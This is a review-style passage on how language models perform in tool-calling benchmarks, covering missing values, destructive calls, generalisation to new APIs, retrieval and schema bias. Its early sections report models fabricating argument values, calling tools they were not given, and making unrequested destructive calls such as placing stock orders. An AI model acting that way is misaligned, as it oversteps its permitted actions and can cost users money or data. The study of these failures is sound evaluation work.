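| Model | Value missing: asks | Value missing: passes | Tool missing: refuses | Tool missing: passes |
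|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |

xLAM-2, an open family trained specially for tool calls, had by far the highest pass rates in this table and almost never asked. When a value was missing, models with this habit made one up, such as `my_token` or `card123`. The user then supplied the real value, the model called the tool again, and the conversation ended in the right state. With `search_flights`, an invented date would cost the traveller a few seconds. With a tool that charges a card, the first call might already have done the damage.

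xLAM-2 models often called a tool even when it was missing. Zhao and colleagues had two language-model raters audit 78 conversations in which xLAM-2-8b should have refused but didn't, and in 92.3% of them it had called the withheld tool. In one case it placed a correct order for 150 Tesla shares through a tool that was not on its list, then placed the order again when the tool came back. Such a call is invalid, and a harness that checks tool names would have rejected it. Invented values are harder to stop, because a made-up value such as `card123` is still a valid string.

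Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing the right kind of response is the bottleneck in multi-turn tool use. Their results clearly show that BFCL rewards some models for bad decisions, but "bottleneck" is too strong. On BFCL's ordinary multi-turn conversations, where calls are wanted, GPT-5.4 made calls in 99.0% of cases but passed only 57.0%, so most of its failures must have come from what it called and what it did afterwards. Qwen3-8B likewise usually chose to ask when a value was missing, but then usually failed. The measure of response type is also rough. It detects questions and refusals by matching lists of phrases, and it gives credit for a question at any point in the conversation, even if it is the wrong question.

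Correcting the models again involved a trade-off between calling and abstaining. When a call looked suspicious, Zhao and colleagues withdrew it and told the model not to call a tool that turn. ToolACE-2-8B, another model specialised in tool calls, then refused in 48.5% of the missing-tool conversations, up from 12.5%. But pass rates fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, largely because the model also received the instruction on turns where it needed to make a call.

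### Destructive calls that nobody requested

BFCL's multi-turn checker can also miss extra calls. A model that deletes a file and creates it again leaves the same state as one that never touched it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, built a scorer that counts what happens along the way. It works in three steps:

1. **Find out what each function does.** They ran all 128 functions in BFCL's simulators and compared the state before and after. This identified 49 that change something.
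2. **Decide which changes are destructive.** Two people and two language models judged whether each change deletes or overwrites data, reaches other people, moves money or acts on the physical world. One vote was enough, and 24 functions qualified.
3. **Replay the logs.** The scorer repeats every call a model made and counts each destructive call beyond those in the reference.

To pass, a conversation must satisfy BFCL's own checker, contain no extra destructive call and not repeat a change that takes effect twice. These are some results for the 200 conversations in BFCL's basic multi-turn category:

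| Model | BFCL score | Score with the new rules | Extra destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B scored highest of the 13 models tested under BFCL's rules, but it lost 14.5 points under the new rules and fell behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. The ranking of the 11 open models hardly changed. Extra destructive calls were most common when a tool was missing, because models used another tool in its place. In those cases, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 extra destructive calls, and its score dropped from 72.0% to 50.0%. This is like our traveller's assistant buying the ticket because it has no tool for holding a seat.

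Not all of these calls would upset a user, because the list of destructive functions includes the command that writes text to a file, and a call counts as extra whenever the reference reached the goal in another way. But the loss for Llama-xLAM-2-8B stayed between 14.0 and 14.5 points whichever annotator's list Kovalenko and Redchych used, so it does not depend on whether a few debatable functions count as destructive.

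A careful assistant might ask before doing something irreversible. BFCL penalises this, because its scripted user never replies and a turn without the expected call fails. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include a destructive call, and none follows a confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added a simple scripted user who answers. Claude Haiku 5.5's score then rose by an average of 4.4 points across the four categories, mostly in conversations where it had received an answer.

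But most of its questions were requests for clarification. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Haiku completed only six with every such call confirmed, and no other model did better. Labeling functions as destructive in the tool descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models.

Models behave very differently when their instructions require confirmation. On τ²-bench, a test with simulated airline and retail customers, a written policy requires models to get the customer's consent before changing the database. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 got consent before every change and GPT-5 before at least 98% of changes, while Qwen3-14B did so for only about a third. Kovalenko and Redchych tested different models, so the results are only loosely comparable, but strong models at least seem able to ask for permission when a rule requires it. It is less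 clear that they should ask without such a rule, since a traveller who writes "book the 07:40 flight" has arguably given permission already.

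## Why does learning thousands of APIs not prepare a model for a new one?

Each airline designs its own API, so an assistant that works well with one airline's `search_flights` may fail with another's. An invented second tool shows how much can change:

| | `search_flights` | Another airline's `fare_query` |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lists flights on one day | Lists the cheapest fare for each day of a month |
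| Argument names | `origin`, `destination` | `dep`, `arr` |
| Number and nesting | Four arguments, side by side | Eleven arguments, with the route inside a `trip` object |
| Form of the values | `LIS`, `2027-03-12`, euros | `Lisbon`, `12/03/27`, cents |
| Documentation | A description of every argument | Names and types only |
| Change over time | None | The airline renames `arr` to `dest` in May |

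Two pieces of prose have much more in common than two APIs do. A news report and a novel share nearly all their grammar and most of their vocabulary, so what a model learns from one helps it predict the other. What it learns about an argument name such as `date` transfers less reliably, because each developer chooses the date format. If the documentation doesn't specify whether `12/03/27` means 12 March or 3 December, the model has to guess.

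APIs share some conventions. Most have English names, many accept JSON, and standards such as airport codes recur. The model also receives a schema for each tool, so it doesn't need to have seen the tool before. How well it handles a new API depends on whether practice on many APIs taught it to read any schema or only the conventions of the APIs it practised on.

### ToolLLM: training on 16,464 APIs

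For *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues collected APIs in 2023 from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer services such as weather data and sports results. They found 53,190 APIs but kept only 16,464 after removing those that were unreliable or did not work. ChatGPT then produced most of the training data:

1. **Sample.** They picked a few APIs and gave ChatGPT the documentation, along with three example requests written by people.
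2. **Write requests.** ChatGPT wrote requests that these APIs could meet and listed the APIs that each request needed. This gave nearly 200,000 pairs.
3. **Solve them.** ChatGPT tried to meet the requests by calling the real APIs. They kept 126,486 successful solutions, including many that used several tools.

They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these solutions and named the result ToolLLaMA. The aim was for the model to learn to work from documentation, so that a new API would need only documentation and no further training. They tested this with tools that were absent from the training data. These are the pass rates on requests that needed one tool:

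| Test | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| New requests for familiar tools | 57.0% | 54.5% |
| New tools in a familiar category | 61.0% | 65.0% |
| New tools in a new category | 62.0% | 60.5% |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools than on familiar ones, and Qin and colleagues concluded that it generalised well to unseen APIs. But they gave each model the right APIs for the request, so their test did not measure whether it could find them. They also had ChatGPT judge whether each attempt passed, and its standard seems to have been lenient. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) took 300 ToolLLM requests that needed several tools and had GPT-4 check whether the final answers were reasonable and accurate. ToolLLaMA passed 61% under the original measure, but only 15% of its answers passed GPT-4's check. ChatGPT scored almost the same on both, so ToolLLaMA roughly matched the model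 that taught it, but both usually failed to answer the request.

### ToLeaP: new tools from the same source

*ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) repeated ToolLLM's training with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on 70 BFCL items whose tools also came from RapidAPI. The paper reports a failure rate of 25.7%, which fits 18 failures, but gives the count as 28, which would be 40%. Even at the lower rate, the model failed on about one in four items after training on more than 16,000 APIs from the same marketplace. It also failed on 22.9% of the items in another test, SealTools, and on 86.6% in RoTBench, which adds varying amounts of noise to its tools.

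Chen, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ToolACE, a set of synthetic tool calls. Fine-tuning the same model on about 100 times as much data from many sources improved performance by only about 5%, and they found that adding data could also make a model worse. In a third version, the model attempted tasks from the public part of ToolACE and trained on its failures as well as the correct solutions. This approach improved performance by about 3% with less data than the original ToolACE set.

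The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the larger collection also mixed formats and levels of quality. A hundred times more data with a consistent format and quality might have helped more. But the result is a good reason for a developer not to expect much from adding every available dataset.

### Shortcut learning or the wrong format?

Chen, Song and colleagues blame shortcut learning. They found that models based on Llama-3.1-8B often copied words from the request into the arguments without checking the form the tool required, much like entering `Lisbon` where a tool needs an airport code. Synthetic training data may encourage this, because when ChatGPT writes a request from a tool's documentation, it can easily put each value in the form the tool accepts, so that copying works.

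They also gave models correct reasoning written by people, which fixed more than half of the earlier failures. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the reasoning may have revealed the answer. They noticed that models sometimes copied values from the reasoning.

A mismatch between the format a model was trained on and the one a test expects could also cause failures. Some of the scores in *ToLeaP* are hard to explain any other way:

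| Model | BFCL, single-turn calls | T-Eval, instructions in JSON | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 96.9% | 44.5% |
| The same model trained on ToolLLM's data | 85.0% | 94.7% | 44.7% |
| The same model trained on ToolACE | 87.5% | 17.8% | 2.5% |

Training on ToolACE raised the model's BFCL score by almost three points but reduced its score on API-Bank, another test of tool calls, to nearly zero. The model had probably learned to write calls in one format and kept using it when API-Bank required another. It is unlikely to have lost its ability to choose tools and values on API-Bank while improving on BFCL.

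The original ToolLLaMA, based on Llama 2, scored zero on every kind of BFCL call and 100% on irrelevance items. Two versions of Mistral-7B had the same scores, although Verma found that Mistral-7B made a correct call on more than half of ordinary BFCL items. The checker probably could not parse these models' calls, as with the model that Verma excluded.

This explanation doesn't work for the newer ToolLLaMA. It scored 85.0% on BFCL, so the checker could clearly parse most of its calls. But its base model had scored 84.8%, so there is little reason to think that training on ToolLLM's data caused it to take shortcuts. The base model may already have made many of the same mistakes. Format mismatch probably explains the scores near zero, and copying without conversion is a plausible cause of many of the remaining errors. The clearest finding is that training on thousands of APIs barely improved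 the score of a model that could already call tools.

### More varied requests and values

Training sets for tool use usually contain many tools, but the examples for each can be very similar. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) points out that ToolACE's currency arguments are mostly `USD`. A model trained on such data gets little practice with other currencies.

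To measure the diversity of arguments, they took 20 values of the same type, such as city names, and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the values in cluster i. The reported scores fit a logarithm to base 2. If all 20 values fall into one cluster, H is 0, and if each has its own cluster, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common clusters that would produce the same score:

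| Source of the values | Entropy | Equivalent number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Greenstein and colleagues | 4.32 | 20 |
| APIGen, another synthetic dataset | 3.84 | 14 |
| ToolACE | 3.40 | 11 |
| Repeatedly asking a model for values | 1.85 to 2.35 | 4 to 5 |

Their own data reached the maximum score, but that means less because they had generated the data to score well on this measure. They also measured how well the values compressed together, since similar text compresses better. The second measure ranked the datasets in the same order.

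They measured the diversity of the requests by vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. One measure, tree edit distance, counts the changes needed to turn the grammatical structure of one sentence into that of another. The average was 23.4 for their requests, 20.0 for APIGen's and 17.2 for ToolACE's. To produce this variety, they first chose a call and then had a language model write several requests that would lead to it. If E is the set of requests chosen so far and D measures the diversity of a set, a new request c adds

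D(E ∪ {c}) − D(E)

They ranked the candidates by how much each added on several such measures, then combined the rankings. A filter removed requests that were unrealistic or did not match the call. They checked 100 requests from each of the three datasets by hand and found the datasets about equally accurate.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset, using the same number of examples, about 1,800. These are some of the results on BFCL:

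| BFCL items | Their data | ToolACE | APIGen | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 85.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 38.3% |
| One call, one tool on offer | 82.0% | 78.3% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| One call, several tools on offer | 91.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| Several calls to different tools | 80.0% | 55.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| No tool fits | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Training on the more varied data gave the best overall score by more than seven points, although APIGen did better on two of these kinds of item. Models trained on the varied data also led by about four points when tested on ToolACE's and APIGen's own examples.

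Diversity may not explain all of that lead. Greenstein and colleagues also added tools that resembled the right one but did not fit the request, which gives the model good practice at choosing among several tools. The Llama model's score without fine-tuning is also strangely low. It got 50% in this test on the simple Python items in BFCL, while *ToLeaP* reports 94% for the same model on those items. Differences in the prompt or the expected format probably explain most of that gap, so all three datasets may have helped largely by teaching the model this test's format. The lead over the other datasets is still useful evidence, because all three models were trained and tested in the same way.

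### When the documentation is the problem

A model cannot learn a convention from documentation that leaves it out. Yuan and colleagues describe three common faults in tool documentation. It is inconsistent, because every source has its own layout, and redundant, because it contains web addresses, prices and identifiers that the model doesn't need. It is also often incomplete; one film database's documentation has an empty description for a required argument, `with_rt_ratings`, and doesn't explain when to use it.

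The documentation is also long. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of 2,530 tokens per tool in ToolLLM's data and 3,881 in RestBench, a test built on web services. They had ChatGPT rewrite each tool's documentation as a short description of what the tool does, with an example of when to use it and which values to enter. They then checked the example values by running the tools with them. The new versions averaged 748 tokens for ToolLLM's tools and 103 for RestBench's.

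Rewriting the documentation helped every model that they tested this way on the 300 requests. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged reasonable and accurate:

| Model | Original documentation | Rewritten documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 24.0% | 65.0% |
| ChatGPT | 15.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 77.0% |

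The small Llama model with better documentation did far better than ToolLLaMA, which had trained on thousands of these APIs but scored 15% with the original documentation. ToolLLaMA had an older base model, so this isn't a fair comparison of training and documentation. Yuan and colleagues did not test ToolLLaMA with the rewritten documentation because the model was poor at following instructions. A model that has learned one layout so narrowly may be unable to benefit from a clearer one.

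Reviewers who checked a sample of the output found that the share of calls with invalid arguments fell from 25% to 6% for ChatGPT and from 17% to 1% for GPT-4. Neither model still called nonexistent tools. The rewriting both removed clutter and added examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. These models are old, and the best models of late 2026 may gain less, since GPT-4o already gained less than GPT-4, but a missing date convention would still be a problem for any of them.

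Good documentation can also go out of date. When Chen, Song and colleagues tried to rerun ToolLLM's test, updates to RapidAPI's services had broken some connections. Several other tool benchmarks also needed repairs because their APIs had changed. A model that has memorised how an API worked in 2023 may therefore perform worse than one that relies on the current schema.

### Why too many tools get in the way

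ToolLLM's 16,464 APIs belong to 3,451 RapidAPI services. The documentation averages 2,530 tokens per service, or about 8.7 million tokens in total. Even the shorter versions would take up about 2.6 million tokens, and the model would have to process them for every request.

Smaller catalogues fit in the prompt but can still lower accuracy. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, added randomly chosen, irrelevant tools to BFCL items, which normally offer fewer than ten. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 59.9% with 10 tools to 43.3% with 50. They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 20 tools:

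| What the model received | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the right tools | 66.9% | 74.2% | 81.9% |
| BFCL's usual list | 64.1% | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| 20 tools | 37.0% | 53.5% | 69.2% |
| The best matches from those 20 | 52.0% | 55.2% | 62.2% |

The smallest model lost 27 points when the list grew to 20 tools, and the largest lost about 8. Larger models therefore seem to handle long tool lists much better, at least when the extra tools are irrelevant. A list with several similar flight-search tools would probably be harder.

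### Retrieval and tool search

In the last row of the table, a program called a retriever compared the request with every tool's description and passed only the best matches to the model. The retriever in this test, BM25, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It needs no training, but it could miss a tool described as "air fares" when the traveller asks for a "flight". A dense retriever may find that tool because it turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

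Retrieval raised the smallest model's score by 15 points but lowered the 7B model's by 7. If the retriever leaves out the right tool, the model cannot make the right call, and the 7B model had been fairly good at finding the tool by itself. Chen, Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk by dividing all the tools into groups and having the model attempt a call with each group. A program discarded invalid calls, and the model then chose again from the remaining tools. This raised the 7B model's score to 77.2% with 20 tools, slightly above its score with BFCL's usual list, but it requires running the model several times for each request.

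Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, a set of requests for machine-learning models, and found that a weak retriever can make it much less accurate. ToolLLaMA made a correct call 86% to 89% of the time when it was given the right API, but only 17% to 51% of the time when it used their retriever. The retriever had worked well on the ToolLLM APIs it was trained on, so the retriever itself had difficulty with an unfamiliar catalogue.

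Better descriptions also help retrievers find the right tools. Yuan and colleagues tested a general-purpose OpenAI retriever on requests that needed several tools. They scored it with NDCG, which is 100 when all the right tools are at the top of the list. Rewriting the descriptions raised the score for the first five results from 38.8 to 85.6, slightly above the 82.5 of a retriever trained on ToolLLM's data.

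Newer models still sometimes benefit from a shorter list. *TRACER* (2026) describes a retriever that takes the course of the task into account. When it chose 5 tools from 128, GPT-5.4's accuracy in picking the right one was 4.7 points higher than with the full list. Two of the other three models also improved, and Grok-4 stayed about the same. But on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with every tool in the prompt, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. Crowding in the prompt cannot fully explain the gains, because they were generally larger when the catalogue was smaller. The retriever's selection may also give the model useful hints about the next step.

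With tool search, the model starts with a search tool instead of the whole catalogue and decides what to look for. It writes a query such as "find flights by date", receives a few matching schemas, and can then choose one or search again. This helps when a request involves both a flight and a hotel, because the model can search for each separately instead of mixing words from two unrelated needs in one query.

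### Small models trained to choose tools

Models can learn to search for tools well. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to select tools in three stages. The model first breaks the request into steps. BM25 then retrieves up to 15 tools for each step, and the model selects one of them.

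They began with SFT on examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a 402-billion-parameter model from 2025, and continued with RL. The reward for planning depends on what the retriever finds. Precision is the share of planned steps that lead to a needed tool. If the request needs N tools and the retriever ranks them at positions ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then

recall = (1/N) (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + …)

and a tool that no step finds adds nothing. The reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the traveller wants a flight and a hotel, and the model plans three steps: find a flight, find a hotel and check the weather. If the flight tool comes first in its list and the hotel tool second, precision is 2/3, recall is 3/4 and the reward is 0.71. Without the weather step, the reward rises to 0.86. For selection, the reward is simply 1 for the right tool and 0 for any other.

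The models trained on one part of ToolLLM's data, with 1,419 APIs. Zhou and colleagues then tested them on other catalogues without further training. A model succeeded only if it chose exactly the right set of tools. For Maverick, the table shows the best of the methods they tried:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same catalogue, new requests | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
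| Another part of ToolLLM, 11,474 APIs | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Even the 1.7B model beat Maverick on the original catalogue, scoring 37.6%. On every new catalogue, the trained 8B model did much better than the untrained one, so practice on some APIs can help with others when the model learns how to search and compare descriptions. The trained models also improved when Zhou and colleagues replaced BM25 with a stronger retriever that the models had never trained with.

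The comparison with Maverick makes the small models look somewhat better than they are. Zhou and colleagues filtered the official answers in the same way for training and testing, so the trained models could learn how many tools an answer usually contained, while Maverick had only a few examples in its prompt. This mattered because one extra tool counted as a complete failure. Maverick also won on TaskBench with a method without a separate planning stage, which Zhou and colleagues take to suggest that planning depends partly on knowledge of the domain.

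The best small model chose the wrong set of tools for more than half of the requests, even on the catalogue it had trained on. Choosing tools is also only the first part of a call. After choosing `fare_query`, a model would still have to discover that this airline's API requires `Lisbon` instead of `LIS`.

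## Why does performance change when the same actions are offered through a different interface?

An airline can change its tool schema without changing what its tools do. It might rename `search_flights`, combine it with other tools or ask for the origin, destination and date in separate calls, and the traveller would still get the same list of flights. A model that has learned to search for flights should cope with all of these versions, but many don't. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "schema bias" for a change in success when a model gets the same actions through a different but equivalent schema.

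### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

For this study, from September 2026, Liu and colleagues built a simulator with 168 actions in 12 areas, such as setting a thermostat, planning a route or scheduling a meeting. They then wrote nine operators, each of which changes the original schemas in one way. Our airline's tool would change like this:

| Operator | What happens to `search_flights` |
|---|---|
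| Merge | It becomes one option in a larger tool |
| Split | It becomes several tools, such as one for each departure airport |
| Nest arguments | Its four arguments go inside a single `options` object |
| Rename | It becomes `airline_search_flights`, or a meaningless code such as `fn_30b7` |
| Strip descriptions | It keeps its names and types but loses its explanations |
| Reorder arguments | `max_price` comes first |
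| Transaction | It takes one argument per call, between an opening and a closing call |
| Reference resolution | The model sends "Lisbon" to another tool and gets back a code to use as the origin |
| Schema discovery | It stays hidden until the model asks for a list of tools |

Suppose the airline merges all its tools into one named `execute`. The traveller's search becomes:

```json
{"name": "execute",
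 "arguments": {"operation": "search_flights",
               "search_flights::origin": "LIS",
               "search_flights::destination": "BER",
               "search_flights::date": "2027-03-12",
               "search_flights::max_price": 150}}
```

If the airline instead splits the tool by departure airport, the origin moves into the tool's name:

```json
{"name": "search_flights_from_LIS",
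 "arguments": {"destination": "BER", "date": "2027-03-12",
               "max_price": 150}}
```

As a transaction, the same search takes six calls:

```text
begin_search_flights()          (returns the identifier "t81")
set_search_flights_origin(txn_id="t81", origin="LIS")
set_search_flights_destination(txn_id="t81", destination="BER")
set_search_flights_date(txn_id="t81", date="2027-03-12")
set_search_flights_max_price(txn_id="t81", max_price=150)
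commit_search_flights(txn_id="t81")
```

The search runs only after the last call, and the model has to copy the identifier correctly five times.

Software in the simulator translates every call back into the original action before running it. To check that the schemas were equivalent, Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions for each schema, ran them and compared the resulting actions and states with those of the originals. In about 50,000 checks, they found three errors in the rewriting code, which they fixed before testing any model.

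### How much success depends on the schema

Liu and colleagues gave every model the same 2,748 requests. Of these, 585 needed one action, 1,747 needed several independent actions and 416 needed steps that built on one another. A model succeeded only if it carried out exactly the right actions. When it made an invalid call, it received an error message and could try again. The researchers tested nine open models on 32 schemas (the original and 31 rewritten versions) and two closed models on 13.

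Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%, though that range seems to combine different models. A single model's success rate could also vary widely with the interface. Gemma-4-12B succeeded on 79% of requests with the original schema and on none when all the tools in an area were merged into one.

Merging all the tools in an area lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, although the paper's detailed results give a median of 17. Splitting did little harm, even when it produced more than ten times as many tools. The damage from merging also depended on how the merged tool took its arguments. In the flat version, as in the `execute` example, each argument's name includes the action it belongs to. In the nested version, all the actions share one `arguments` object. In the third version, each action has its own object, and the model chooses an action by filling one of them.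 These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Original schema | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, one object per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 69% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |

No version worked well for every model. Gemma failed completely with the flat version but lost only three points with separate objects. Qwen3-4B kept about half its success with the flat version but almost none with separate objects.

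Apart from being unfamiliar, the nested version may be harder because its shared object lists the arguments of every action together, so the schema no longer shows which arguments belong to which action. The software can still translate a correct nested call, but the model has less information for writing one. This probably explains some of the 64 points that Qwen3.5-27B lost, since it had almost no trouble with the other two versions.

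Performance also depends on which actions are grouped into the same merged tool. When Liu and colleagues divided all 168 actions among 12 merged tools, seven of eight models did better with related actions grouped together than with random groups, by 6 to 46 points. The names of the merged tools mattered much less. An airline that has to merge its tools should therefore group `search_flights` with other searches rather than with baggage claims.

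Most changes to a single tool had small effects. Nesting or reordering its arguments, or removing its descriptions, changed each open model's success rate by at most four percentage points. Replacing tool names with meaningless codes cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27%, but changed the others by at most three points. A model can usually recognise the right tool from either a clear name or a clear description.

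### Losses from longer protocols

Performance fell most when the interface spread one action over several calls. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. Six of the seven older open models scored between 3% and 29% with schema discovery, while the two newest open models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, handled both protocols.

A model that has to make more calls will probably complete fewer requests correctly, even if it is just as accurate on each call. In this test, a request needed an average of 2.8 actions, with 2.4 arguments each. The transaction schema uses a separate call for each argument, plus one to open and one to close each transaction, so the same request takes about 12 calls. If every call had an independent 98% chance of being right, success would be about 94% with the original schema and 78% with transactions.

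But compounding errors can't explain the whole pattern. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% with transactions, about the same as with the original schema. Reference resolution also adds a call, yet the models that made this call correctly did at least as well as before. Whether a longer protocol hurts performance seems to depend heavily on whether the model can follow that particular protocol.

Scores for each of the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, varied by 32 points across schemas. Both models had little trouble with transactions or schema discovery, but they did poorly when tool names had the area added in front and when merged tools each covered a whole area.

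Both of those variants present all 168 actions at once, whereas the original schema presents only the 13 to 18 in the relevant area. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the longer names from that of the larger number of tools for Qwen3-4B. It scored 71% with all 168 tools under their original names and 70% with the longer names, so the longer names did almost no harm. If the same is true of the closed models, much of their 32-point variation comes from the difficulty of choosing among many tools, and less from an unfamiliar way of writing calls.

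To test whether schema bias also occurs outside the simulator, Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks. Merging tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score on BFCL's basic multi-turn items from 73% to 6%, compared with a drop of only one point in the simulator. The main difference may be that the BFCL setup dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or allowing another attempt. A model that recovers easily from its first mistake in one harness can therefore fail almost completely in another that doesn't report the mistake.

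Developers can't easily predict which schema will suit a model. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol in 97% of simple practice instructions but succeeded on only 28% of the real requests. Across the nine open models, schema rankings based on practice instructions had an average correlation of 0.57 with rankings based on the full results, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.72 for rankings based on 36 real requests and 0.81 for those based on 100. An airline choosing between two schemas would learn much more from testing each one on about a hundred real customer requests than from checking whether the model can make an isolated call.

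### The right action in the wrong form

After a merge, many models kept writing calls to the original tools. With our airline, such a model would write `search_flights(origin="LIS", …)` although the only tool available is `execute`. It has chosen the right action, but the call is invalid. To find out how often this happened, Liu and colleagues ran the tests again and had the software carry out these calls instead of rejecting them. The difference is

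schema-form gap = success when the software carries out such calls − success when it rejects them

These are the largest gaps for the flat merged tool:

| Model | Original schema | Merged, calls rejected | Merged, calls carried out | Schema-form gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 76% | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 74% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 55% | 70% | 15 |

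The two Qwen3 models performed worse almost entirely because of the form of their calls. The software rejected 66% of Qwen3-4B's calls to the merged tool, so error messages were not enough to correct the problem. The model may have copied the old name, which still appeared in the list of permitted `operation` values.

Gemma and the Qwen3.5 models had gaps of at most two points. Gemma failed completely with the flat merged tool for a different reason. It usually kept retrying or asking for clarification until it reached the turn limit, without carrying out any action. Schema discovery produced another kind of failure, in which models called the right actions with wrong argument values. These calls were valid, so the models got no error message to learn from.

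When the problem is only one of form, it can be easy to fix. One sentence explaining how to use the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success from 36% to 64%, and a similar sentence about schema discovery raised it from 7% to 52%. Forcing the first call to fit the schema, as strict modes do once a model has started a call, raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success from 7% to 74% with the merged tool and Gemma's from 0% to 50%. But it lowered the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, by 12 points. Explaining transactions helped less, adding at most 10 points, because a model that has been told the protocol can still lose track of an identifier or omit the final call.

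### Training on one schema or several

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training removes schema bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the 12 areas, using either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas. RL rewarded the model for carrying out the right actions and penalized extra actions and broken protocols.

| Schema in the test | Untrained | SFT, original schema | SFT, seven schemas | RL, original schema | RL, seven schemas |
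|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| Merged, flat | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Reference resolution | 77% | 64% | 73% | 83% | 88% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

More practice with the original schema barely helped with the hardest variants. With both training methods, the large gains came when the training data included those variants. Qwen3-4B had probably had plenty of practice with ordinary schemas in earlier training on tool use, so another 2,000 examples taught it little that it could use with other schemas.

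RL had fewer side effects than SFT. Training on the mixture of schemas with RL improved results for all the variants tested, while doing so with SFT lowered success with the original schema by eight points. SFT on the original schema also lowered success by 26 points when the tools in each area were merged into one. RL may have fewer side effects because it reinforces successful calls that the model already makes, while SFT pushes the model to copy someone else's exact calls.

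The size of this advantage is uncertain because four SFT runs on the same mixture scored between 42% and 84% with the original schema. The training requests were also stiff, template-like sentences, while the test requests were conversational. In a separate experiment with 1,000 examples, SFT on conversational requests gave an average score of 71%, compared with 57% for the template versions. RL used the template requests too, without the same drop in performance, so wording can't explain the whole difference, but better examples would probably narrow it.

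The results of RL also depended on whether training included a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers often include this penalty to protect the model's other abilities. In an earlier set of runs with six schemas, success with schema discovery reached 75% without the penalty and only 25% with a small one. The untrained model almost never succeeded with schema discovery, so it had to change its behaviour a lot to learn it.

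Much of what the model learned carried over to new subject areas. In the four areas left out of training, RL kept 65% of its gain with transactions and 71% of its gain with schema discovery, and SFT kept 43% and 67%. New kinds of schema were another matter. Liu and colleagues used SFT on seven altered schemas to measure how far the improvement reached:

| Schema in the test | Change in success (points) |
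|---|---|
| The changes used in training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of one of those changes | +11.2 |
| New combinations of those changes | +8.8 |
| A new way of organising all the areas | +1.2 |
| New kinds of splitting and merging | −2.4 |

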